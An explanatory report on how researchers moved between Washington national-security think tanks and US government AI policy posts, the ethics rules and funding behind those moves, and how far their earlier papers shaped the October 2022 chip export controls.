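# Moves between national-security think tanks and US government AI posts

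## How think tank researchers enter and leave government, and the rules that apply

Since 2019 a small group of researchers has moved between Washington's national-security think tanks and the federal offices that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Critics call this a revolving door, meaning that the same people move between government posts and organisations that try to influence government policy or gain from it. Most of the argument concerns the restrictions that the Biden administration placed on China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

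Moves between think tanks and government are documented, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed policy. An administration that already wants tougher chip controls will hire people who have argued for them, so the policy is as much a cause of the hire as a result of it. Anyone judging a claim of influence needs to know how the person entered government, who paid them, whom they reported to and what the law barred them from doing.

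Think tanks research public policy and publish recommendations. RAND, a large nonprofit, works for US government agencies and private funders. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with Jason Matheny as its founding director. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) works mainly on defence, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) houses the Wadhwani AI Center.

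Three government offices matter most here. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC) coordinate security policy for the president by getting the departments to agree and presenting him with options. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises him on science and technology. Only the third office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can issue binding rules to chipmakers, because it writes and enforces export controls. However, an NSC official may have shaped a chip rule that carries only BIS's name.

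The agencies all recruit from outside because they lack technical staff. Supporters and critics of the think tanks agree on this, according to Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), a Politico investigation that set off much of the later dispute. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded a fellowship program for technical staff, told Politico that agencies would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them.

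### The routes in

The simplest route is a political appointment. The president or an agency head chooses the appointee, the government pays their salary, and a superior in the administration directs their work and can dismiss them. Appointees normally resign from their think tank before taking the post.

Special government employees can keep much more of their previous work than other officials. They are temporary officials or advisers whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year, with or without government pay. *The Trump Staffers Who Get Paid by Private Clients* (Dawsey, Barber and Long, 2025) described how Katie Miller worked for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency while a Republican consulting firm paid her full salary. Special government employees like her do not have to disclose potential conflicts publicly or give up outside work. Miller did not come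 from a think tank, but a think tank researcher could serve on the same terms.

Paid fellowships bring in younger people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that Zwetsloot runs, offers the best-known one in AI policy. Horizon pays fellows' salaries while they work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, and the host directs their daily work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. One fellow, a data scientist, went to BIS and researched whether export controls could reduce risks from the combination of AI and biology. He later received an offer to stay in government.

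The fourth route is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), and it suits universities and nonprofits best because the researcher keeps the old job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets out the procedure in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*:

1. A manager in the agency identifies a need. The candidate must already have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position, a condition that a professor meets more easily than someone whom a nonprofit has just hired in order to place.
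2. Universities qualify as they stand. A nonprofit shows an agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status, and one agency's certification then holds across the government.
3. The agency and the home organisation make a written agreement covering duties, supervision, pay and the conflict-of-interest laws. OPM does not approve it or receive a copy.
4. The two sides negotiate the cost. The agency may pay all of it, some or none, though OPM advises that whoever benefits more should pay more.
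5. The researcher works in the agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. They may lead projects and hand out work, but may not rate, reward or discipline federal staff.
6. The researcher goes back to the old post or a comparable one. If the home organisation stops employing them before the term is up, the assignment ends at once.

None of this is exotic. Agencies have used the program mainly to bring in college and university staff since 1975, as GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989) noted. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.)

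### Who paid Ben Buchanan

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, directed CSET's CyberAI project. Matheny, who had left CSET for the White House in March 2021, used the IPA to bring him in to work on AI policy, and Buchanan went on to a longer White House career. At the time, most of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the foundation. CSET's funding led to the accusation that a billionaire had paid a White House official's wages.

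The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to those records, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

Buchanan's remaining tie to Open Philanthropy is looser. Before entering government he worked at CSET, which depended on Open Philanthropy's grants, and he had a professorship to return to afterwards. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. His answer covers who gave him instructions, but it doesn't rule out CSET's influence on the ideas he brought with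 him.

In other cases, private money did reach White House staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, recounted Politico's finding that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked at OSTP. Other OSTP staff had similar arrangements, and the office's lawyers urged one colleague to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. The source of a staff member's pay is therefore clearer from the cost-sharing terms of the individual agreement than from a label such as "IPA hire" or "fellow."

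Those terms are hard to obtain. It took a records request and about five years for Buchanan's to become public. GAO found in 2022 that OPM did not know how often agencies were using the program because its data were incomplete. GAO recommended that OPM collect more data, but OPM declined. According to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022), OPM replied that new reporting requirements would be burdensome and could discourage agencies from using the program.

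### The donors and the charge of conflict

The sums are large for this field. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million that May for biosecurity. Matheny, RAND's head since July 2022, could decide how to spend both grants. Open Philanthropy also gave nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first fellows, and Good Ventures, another of the couple's charities, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

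Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had made a $30 million grant to its rival OpenAI in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that Horizon's congressional fellows should not work on AI law while their backer had ties to companies that stood to gain from it, and called the arrangement "a conflict of interest". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more worried that fellows and grantees focused on a possible AI catastrophe could draw attention away from bias, privacy and other harms that AI was already causing, and that lawmakers might never learn who was backing them.

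Zwetsloot answered that Horizon does not pursue particular policies, pick fellows for their views on AI risk or steer them to particular offices in Congress. CSET said it alone decides what to research and recommend, and RAND said its rules keep funders from influencing its analysis. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz pledged to put any return on his Anthropic stake back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

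The defenders are more convincing on personal enrichment than on outlook. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited fellowship candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although the foundation also professed to value ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Such an invitation leaves a funder little need to screen candidates for outlook afterwards. However, a source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' opinions vary widely, including on export controls, and some have published essays against the catastrophe arguments.

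In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in letters to four federal agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. The White House had announced that agencies had finished every task the AI executive order set for its first 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suggested that IPA staff on outside salaries had done the work. In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside".

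That conclusion went further than his evidence, which on this point was press reports about Schmidt and Moskovitz. Both men had invested in AI, but neither was an AI company, and Cruz did not show that any company had directed a fellow's work. He also described the IPA as a source of talent at no cost to agencies, but Buchanan's reimbursed salary contradicts this. His questions were better than his accusation because he was asking for information that OPM does not collect. He asked Commerce to name everyone working there under the IPA or a similar program, with their office, their AI duties and a copy of any written agreement. In September 2024 he also wrote to RAND about its role in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

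### What the ethics rules forbid

Five sets of rules apply to these moves. Three are criminal statutes in title 18 of the U.S. Code, one is a federal regulation, and one was a pledge that President Biden required of his appointees.

| Rule | What it forbids | Binds IPA assignees? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Working on a matter in which the official, close family or a current employer has a financial interest | Yes | Yes |
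| 18 U.S.C. 209 | Taking outside pay for doing a government job | Yes, but the home salary is lawful | Yes |
| 5 CFR 2635.502 | Working without clearance on a matter to which a recent employer is a party, if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality | Yes | Yes |
| Biden ethics pledge | Working on a former employer's matters for two years; some lobbying after leaving | No | No |
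| 18 U.S.C. 207 | Certain contacts with the government on someone else's behalf after leaving | Yes | Yes |

Section 208 restricts an IPA assignee more than an appointee who has resigned, because the home organisation still employs the assignee. Buchanan could not have worked on a federal grant to Georgetown. The IPA itself allows the home organisation to keep paying the assignee, so Section 209 bars only extra pay for the government work. Section 209 exempts special government employees, which is why an arrangement like Miller's can be legal. Both sections apply only to the executive branch, so Horizon's fellows in Congress, whom Stretton objected to, come under House and Senate rules instead.

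The impartiality regulation covers employers an official left within the past year, and it applies mainly to matters with specific parties, such as a contract, a grant or a lawsuit. An official can still take part in such a matter if the agency authorises it. *Executive Order 13989* (Biden, 2021) lengthened the period to two years and extended the restriction to most private meetings with a former employer. But the order's pledge bound only political appointees. Its definition of an appointee left out IPA assignees, so someone who arrived on an IPA assignment, as Buchanan did, did not have to sign.

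Section 207 restricts whom former officials may contact, but not which jobs they may take. They may never represent someone else before the government on a specific-party matter that they handled personally and substantially. For two years, the same ban covers matters that were merely under their responsibility in their last year in government. NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees* explains that senior officials also face a "cooling-off" year, during which they may not represent anyone before their former agency on any matter. Former officials may generally still give advice behind the scenes. An exemption that matters for CSET lets university employees contact their old agency on the university's behalf during the cooling-off year, but it does not cover people who leave for an AI company.

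Biden's pledge extended the cooling-off period to two years and barred departing appointees from working as registered lobbyists to the administration. President Trump revoked the order containing the pledge on 20 January 2025. The statutes remain in force, and the one-year restriction was still in the U.S. Code as of 17 November 2026.

All five rules were written to address money and named parties, and think tank influence seldom takes that form. Full compliance is therefore weak evidence that a move had no effect. A chip export rule, for example, applies to a whole industry, and Georgetown is not a party to it and earns nothing from it. A CSET researcher who had spent years recommending such a rule could join the government and help write it without breaching any of the five. Section 208 covers the financial interests of the official's employer, but not those of the employer's funder or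 of a company in which the funder owns shares. No ethics rule forbids officials to keep the beliefs they held at the think tank, which are usually why the administration wanted them.

### Four checks on a claim of influence

The evidence has to come from the history of each decision. Four checks help with that:

1. **Was the person in post, or in contact with the people who were, when officials made the decision?** The date of the decision counts here, and it can fall months before the government publishes anything.
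2. **Does the final text match what the person or their think tank had proposed earlier?** A shared aim, such as slowing China's military use of AI, proves little because half of Washington held it. An unusual threshold or legal mechanism that turns up in both texts is much better evidence.
3. **Do documents or participants confirm it?** Drafts, emails and the testimony of colleagues are worth more than the person's own account. Think tanks have funders to impress and critics have a story to tell, and both can overstate.
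4. **Would it have happened anyway?** Congress, the military, the previous administration or other officials may have been pushing the same way. Even then, a newcomer may have changed the timing or the details of a policy that was already on its way.

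## Who moved, when, and where they went next

Six people come up repeatedly in the argument over think tanks and AI policy. Five worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and four of them had come from CSET. The sixth, Gregory Allen, worked at the Pentagon.

| Person | Think tank before | Government posts | Dates in government | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET | OSTP and NSC | March 2021 to June 2022 | RAND |
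| Tarun Chhabra | Brookings, CSET | NSC | 2021 to 2025 | Anthropic, with a Hoover fellowship |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | OSTP, NSC, White House special adviser for AI | 2021 to 2025 | Johns Hopkins |
| Saif Khan | CSET | NSC, House China committee, Commerce Department | Not in his biography | Institute for Progress |
| Jeff Alstott | None | NSC, OSTP | Left before October 2023 | RAND |
| Gregory Allen | CNAS (adjunct) | Pentagon's Joint AI Center | September 2019 to early 2022 | CSIS, then his own firm |

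Chhabra and Buchanan were in the White House both when BIS issued the October 2022 controls and when President Biden signed the AI executive order a year later. Matheny and Allen had left government before either event. Khan's moves are the hardest to date. He cannot have joined the House's China committee before January 2023, when the House created it, but no similar event helps date his other posts.

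### The Biden White House group

Before he became a think tank director, Matheny ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. In 2018, the year before CSET opened, Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023).

In March 2021 he went back into government with three titles, which the news site FedScoop listed:

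- coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC
- deputy director for national security at OSTP
- deputy assistant to the president, covering the same field as the NSC post

The commission, which Congress had set up, had published its recommendations on national AI policy earlier that month, and Matheny's new job included overseeing some of the changes. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser and one of Matheny's new bosses, had already publicly backed the commission's broad aims after a briefing. This makes it harder to trace a White House policy to CSET, Matheny's think tank, because an idea he brought with him could have come from the commission instead.

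Matheny left in June 2022, after about fifteen months, and took over RAND in July.

Tarun Chhabra had also worked in government before, as a speechwriter for a defense secretary and in strategic planning at the NSC. He had directed a project on international order at the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, and been a senior fellow at CSET. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he worked at the NSC again from 2021 to 2025 and led policy development on export controls, among much else. His last titles there were deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. Matheny had held both titles, so Chhabra probably took them over when Matheny left.

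Saif Khan trained as a physicist and practised intellectual property law before becoming a research fellow at CSET. *Saif Khan*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), lists three government posts: director for technology and national security at the NSC, senior adviser to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and principal adviser on AI policy to the Commerce Secretary. The NSC coordinates chip policy for the White House, and the Commerce Department writes the rules. Khan is now a fellow at IFP, a Washington think tank. By October 2025 he was publishing there on whether the United States should sell advanced Nvidia chips to China, much the same subject he had handled in government.

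Buchanan rose from his IPA assignment to White House special adviser for AI, responsible for coordinating the administration's AI work. He then became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins rather than returning to Georgetown. He reportedly also advises Anthropic, although the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* lists only the professorship.

Jeff Alstott worked in government first, managing research programs at IARPA and then holding posts at the NSC and OSTP, before he founded RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy. His biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), also lists him as running a forecasting program at the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, while at RAND.

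Matheny's hiring of Buchanan is the only documented hire within this group. The other links are inferences from job titles. Khan and Alstott were both directors for technology and national security at the NSC, which suggests that they worked for the coordinator, a post that Matheny held and Chhabra probably took over. If so, four of the five passed through one small NSC team. Alstott also worked at IARPA, the White House and RAND, as Matheny had. None of this proves patronage, but colleagues who already agree can push in the same direction without instructions from a think tank.

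### Gregory Allen's route

Allen, by contrast, did his best-known work on chips after he left government. In September 2019 he joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI. Stevens (2019) announced the move for CNAS in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* and praised Allen's report on China's AI strategy.

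He was only an adjunct fellow at CNAS, though. His main job before the Pentagon was at Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, where he led market analysis and competitive strategy. He would therefore count as both a think tank researcher and an industry employee entering government.

Allen served under both Trump and Biden and rose to director of strategy and policy at the center. CSIS (2022) announced his arrival on 14 April 2022, nearly six months before the chip controls. He became the founding director of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center. In April 2026 he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He now runs Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of technology, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

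Allen's successor, Aalok Mehta, came to the think tank from industry. He had worked on technology policy at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives, then ran domestic policy at OpenAI during the launch of ChatGPT and led responsible AI policy at Google. CSIS (2025) named him director of the Wadhwani center in November 2025, some months before Allen left. Critics of the revolving door mostly look at where officials go after government, so they would miss a later move from industry to a think tank.

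### Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust

In September 2023 Anthropic named Matheny, by then at RAND, as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and a majority of them within four years. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Matheny therefore had no Anthropic shares whose value a government decision could raise, but he did take on a duty to Anthropic's stated mission while RAND was advising on federal AI policy.

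Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. That explanation comes from an Anthropic note that a reader quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Matheny still held the seat when President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October.

Stein-Perlman doubted that the Trust had much power, because large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has confirmed that such provisions exist. Jay Kreps, a director whose appointment Anthropic publicly attributed to the Trust, joined the board in 2024, after Matheny had left. Matheny probably had little effect on Anthropic in his few months as a trustee. But his critics were worried about Anthropic's effect on RAND, a concern that a weak Trust does not address.

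Since then the Trust has drawn several members from think tanks. Anthropic announced in 2025 that Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, had joined. CNAS also publishes recommendations on AI policy, so the conflict that Matheny resigned to avoid seems to apply to Fontaine. Anthropic later added Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who is a fellow at Brookings. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, became a trustee in January 2026. Anthropic has since announced that he left the Trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, moved from the Trust to government in April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute.

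### The move towards AI companies

Officials who left in 2022 went to think tanks, Allen to CSIS and Matheny to RAND. ChatGPT came out only that November, and AI companies had far fewer policy jobs then. By the time the Biden administration ended in January 2025, the companies were actively hiring. Chhabra became Anthropic's head of national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked at Biden's National Economic Council, was already at the company when he arrived, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

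Chhabra stayed connected to think tanks as a distinguished visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In February 2026, he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The heading of the commission's document *Tarun Chhabra* listed only his Hoover title, and the text below it disclosed his job at Anthropic. Anyone who read only the witness list would have taken him for an academic.

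Among the five White House alumni, only Chhabra is known to have taken a full-time job at an AI company. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, provides evidence of a broader shift. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry on 3 August 2026. Nine days later the total had passed 100. By then OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the defence software company Palantir 3, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Anthropic's 14 include Chhabra and two other former NSC staff, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee.

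These numbers are a decent floor on how many officials made the move, but they should not be stretched further:

- **There is no rate.** The researchers searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, and did not follow everyone who left government. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the tracker also takes in some senior career staff, so 98 may be a small share.
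- **"AI industry" is broad.** It covers chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir together account for fewer than half of the people on the list.
- **Most of the list has no known link to think tanks.** Joel Meyer, who now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, came from the Department of Homeland Security. Two of OpenAI's hires came from the Commerce office that subsidised chip factories.
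- **The tracker covers one administration.** It cannot show whether Biden's officials went to AI companies more often than Trump's.

Beyond counting, the project aims to get a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. That aim is a reason to check its definitions, though it does not make the individual entries wrong.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hires

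David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's first AI czar, has been the most vocal critic of Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. On 1 March 2026 he posted about them alongside a December 2024 clip in which the investor Marc Andreessen said the Biden administration had planned to confine AI to a few large companies under government control. Sacks argued that the officials behind that plan now worked for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported the post approvingly.

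He gave a fuller version on a podcast later that month. He argued that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models or sell AI chips abroad. He called this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, because large firms can bear costs that newcomers cannot. But as MRC Free Speech America also reported, he acknowledged that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, and described his own objection as philosophical.

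An unnamed former Trump official was harsher, calling Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials" in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. The Information reported that the hires also annoyed people working on AI inside the administration. Anthropic planned to hire a Republican for a senior policy job, then dropped the plan and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

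In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already replied to earlier criticism. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), he said that Anthropic held federal contracts, supported the president's AI action plan, preferred a single national standard for AI and had hired senior former Trump officials. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) reported that the company put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, on its board in February 2026. Sacks's post about the Biden hires came about two weeks after the appointment.

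Sacks is right that the hires fit the company's policy positions. Chhabra led work on export controls in government and later joined a company that supports them. But a company looking for someone to argue for chip controls would naturally approach the people who had built them, so the hires alone don't show capture. Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic had influenced Chhabra or his colleagues while they were still in office. OpenAI hired more Biden officials, so the policy disagreement better explains why Sacks singled out Anthropic than the number of hires does.

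His own administration then weakened the argument. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which in effect created a licensing regime that could later extend to other companies, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Biden's former staff had left government long before, so the regime did not depend on people moving between CSET and government.

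### Who runs AI policy under Trump

The second Trump administration recruited its main AI advisers from Silicon Valley. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor, were the chief architects of its early policy. Early in 2026 Sacks moved to the president's council of outside science advisers. Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*), which would take him from industry to government to something like a think tank. The Revolving Door Project also objects to moves from industry into government, particularly by the investors whom Trump appointed as special government employees or put on the science council.

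Think tank researchers also joined the Trump administration, but they did not stay long. Dean Ball came to OSTP in April 2025 from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He helped write the AI action plan and left that August for another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. David Feith's move was closer to the Biden pattern. He had been an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and ran technology and national security at the NSC from early 2025. The White House dismissed him in April, so he had only a few months to turn ideas into rules, compared with the years Biden's team had.

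After Sacks and Krishnan, cabinet members and White House aides shared the work, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles. On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the task force would answer to Trump and Wiles.

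Accounts differ on who leads the task force with him. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) names Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who heads the Office of Personnel Management, as co-chair. Sacks is also a member. None of the members named in these reports came to office from a national-security think tank.

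Wiles has since left the chief of staff's job. Her departure opened a "void" in AI and cyber policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that Clayton was still chairing the task force when it met the AI companies on 3 December. The task force's report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities is due around the start of February 2027.

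## What the moves changed in chip export controls

The October 2022 controls are the strongest case for think tank influence on AI policy. Saif Khan wrote a series of papers on chip controls at CSET before joining the White House in 2021, along with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had also worked at CSET. The rule that followed is close to Khan's papers on the machines that make advanced chips. But Khan wanted civilian companies in China to be able to keep buying the chips themselves, and the rule cut off the most powerful ones for every buyer in the country.

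### How the rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that meets two conditions. First, the chip must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Second, it must score at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI work at the time, only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

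The licence requirement also applies outside the United States. A factory in Taiwan that makes such a chip with American technology or software needs a US licence to ship it to China. Lawyers call this a foreign direct product rule. BIS wrote similar rules for supercomputer parts and for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers.

For chip factories, the test is what the factory makes. Exporters need a licence for any item under US export rules if they know it will help a factory in China that produces one of these:

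- logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less

BIS also listed particular machines that deposit thin layers of metal on a silicon wafer. These need a licence whichever Chinese factory is buying.

Finally, the rule requires American engineers to get a licence to service equipment in these advanced factories, even equipment that US export rules do not otherwise cover. BIS based this requirement on its power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that China mixes its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that exporters often cannot tell where a chip will end up.

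BIS presumes it will refuse most of these licences, but it considers equipment for US-owned or allied-owned factories in China case by case. It expected about 1,700 extra applications a year.

### What Khan and the AI Commission had proposed

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon, as China's main weak point. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold advanced photolithography machines. Khan estimated that without foreign tools, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to the 90-nanometre generation at best. He thanked Jeff Alstott, who later worked on technology at the NSC, among others for comments.

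*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) made the same argument to Brookings readers. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), published the month Biden took office, contains the fullest version. Licensing officers were typically approving exports of chipmaking equipment, so Khan wanted them to start from a presumption of refusal.

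Under his plan, the United States and its allies would first deny China chipmaking tools, so that it had to keep importing advanced chips. They could then refuse chips to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights abusers while selling to everyone else. Khan warned that broad controls on chips could do severe and irreparable harm to the US industry. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* also recommends barring the tools but applying only targeted controls to the chips.

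The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), of which Jason Matheny was a member, reached nearly the same position weeks later. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) focused export controls on high-end chipmaking equipment and called for the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in refusing export licenses for it by default. It warned against "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors". For high-end AI chips, it proposed requiring sales reports and banning their use in mass surveillance.

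The commission's report resembles Khan's paper even in small details. Both list resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers for control, and both suggest atomic layer etching tools as a fallback, in cooperation with Japan and the United Kingdom. Either the commission used Khan's work or it and Khan consulted the same experts. This is better textual evidence of CSET's influence than anything in the BIS rule, but the commission could only make recommendations.

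| Issue | Khan's papers | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced factories | Presume refusal | Presume refusal |
| Tools to control first | Photolithography | Metal deposition |
| US-owned and allied-owned factories in China | Exempt under conditions | Case by case |
| Allies | Act together | United States acts alone |
| Top AI chips for civilian buyers | Allow, but monitor | Presume refusal |
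| Chips that foreign factories make with US technology | Control sparingly | Control |
| Help from Americans | Not among his eight options | Licence required |
| Chinese use of foreign cloud computing | Vet large purchases | Not covered |

The matches on tools are real but not very distinctive. BIS already presumed it would refuse licences for exports to many companies on the Entity List. Khan had compared cut-offs at 45, 28, 16 and 5 nanometres, and BIS chose the 16/14 generation. But manufacturers also switched to three-dimensional transistors at that generation, so an engineer who had never heard of CSET might well have chosen the same cut-off.

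Component controls are a slightly better match. In March 2021 Khan, Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson recommended in a CSET paper that the government keep China from importing the parts needed to build its own chipmaking machines. The 2022 rule requires a licence for items that go into making such equipment in China. However, CSET was not alone in recommending this, as CNAS also recommended controls on equipment and its component parts.

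The US government probably chose to restrict deposition machines because American companies were strong in deposition, whereas a ban on photolithography machines needed Dutch and Japanese help. In 2019, Khan had suggested restricting deposition machines as a fallback in case the Dutch refused.

The papers explain the target of the chip controls better than their severity. Khan had singled out the processors used for training AI. He wanted sellers to report who was buying them, with controls to follow on military users and on anyone developing AI unsafely, and he was willing for the United States to do this alone. But he set his cut-offs by manufacturing generation, rather than by processing score and data rate as BIS did, and he never proposed refusing these chips to all of China.

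### The officials' own accounts

In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan traced the rule to a small White House group made up of Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. They arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. OpenAI's GPT-3 and a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which measured how AI systems improve with more computing power, had persuaded them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them while most of the government was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The plan then went through a long interagency process and was ready in 2022.

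This puts Khan in the White House from 2021, but his own biography does not. It also covers most of Matheny's time there. Matheny left in June 2022, four months before the rule, and by late August the government had told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its best AI chips to China. So he was there for much of the preparation but not the end. Buchanan recalled Matheny asking whether the team could find ten more opportunities like this one, which suggests that he supported the plan but not that he set its terms.

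Buchanan also said that many in the group had "worked out" the theory in print by 2019 and 2020. That is true of tools and the importance of computing power, but not of the chip ban, at least in Khan's case, since Khan was still advising against broad chip controls in January 2021.

*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk interview, suggests why the civilian exemption disappeared. Chhabra said Chinese technology companies stopped resisting when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public life. He thought it was safe to assume that, from then on, China's military and intelligence services would get whatever those companies had. If so, a licence for "civilian use" would have done little to keep chips from them.

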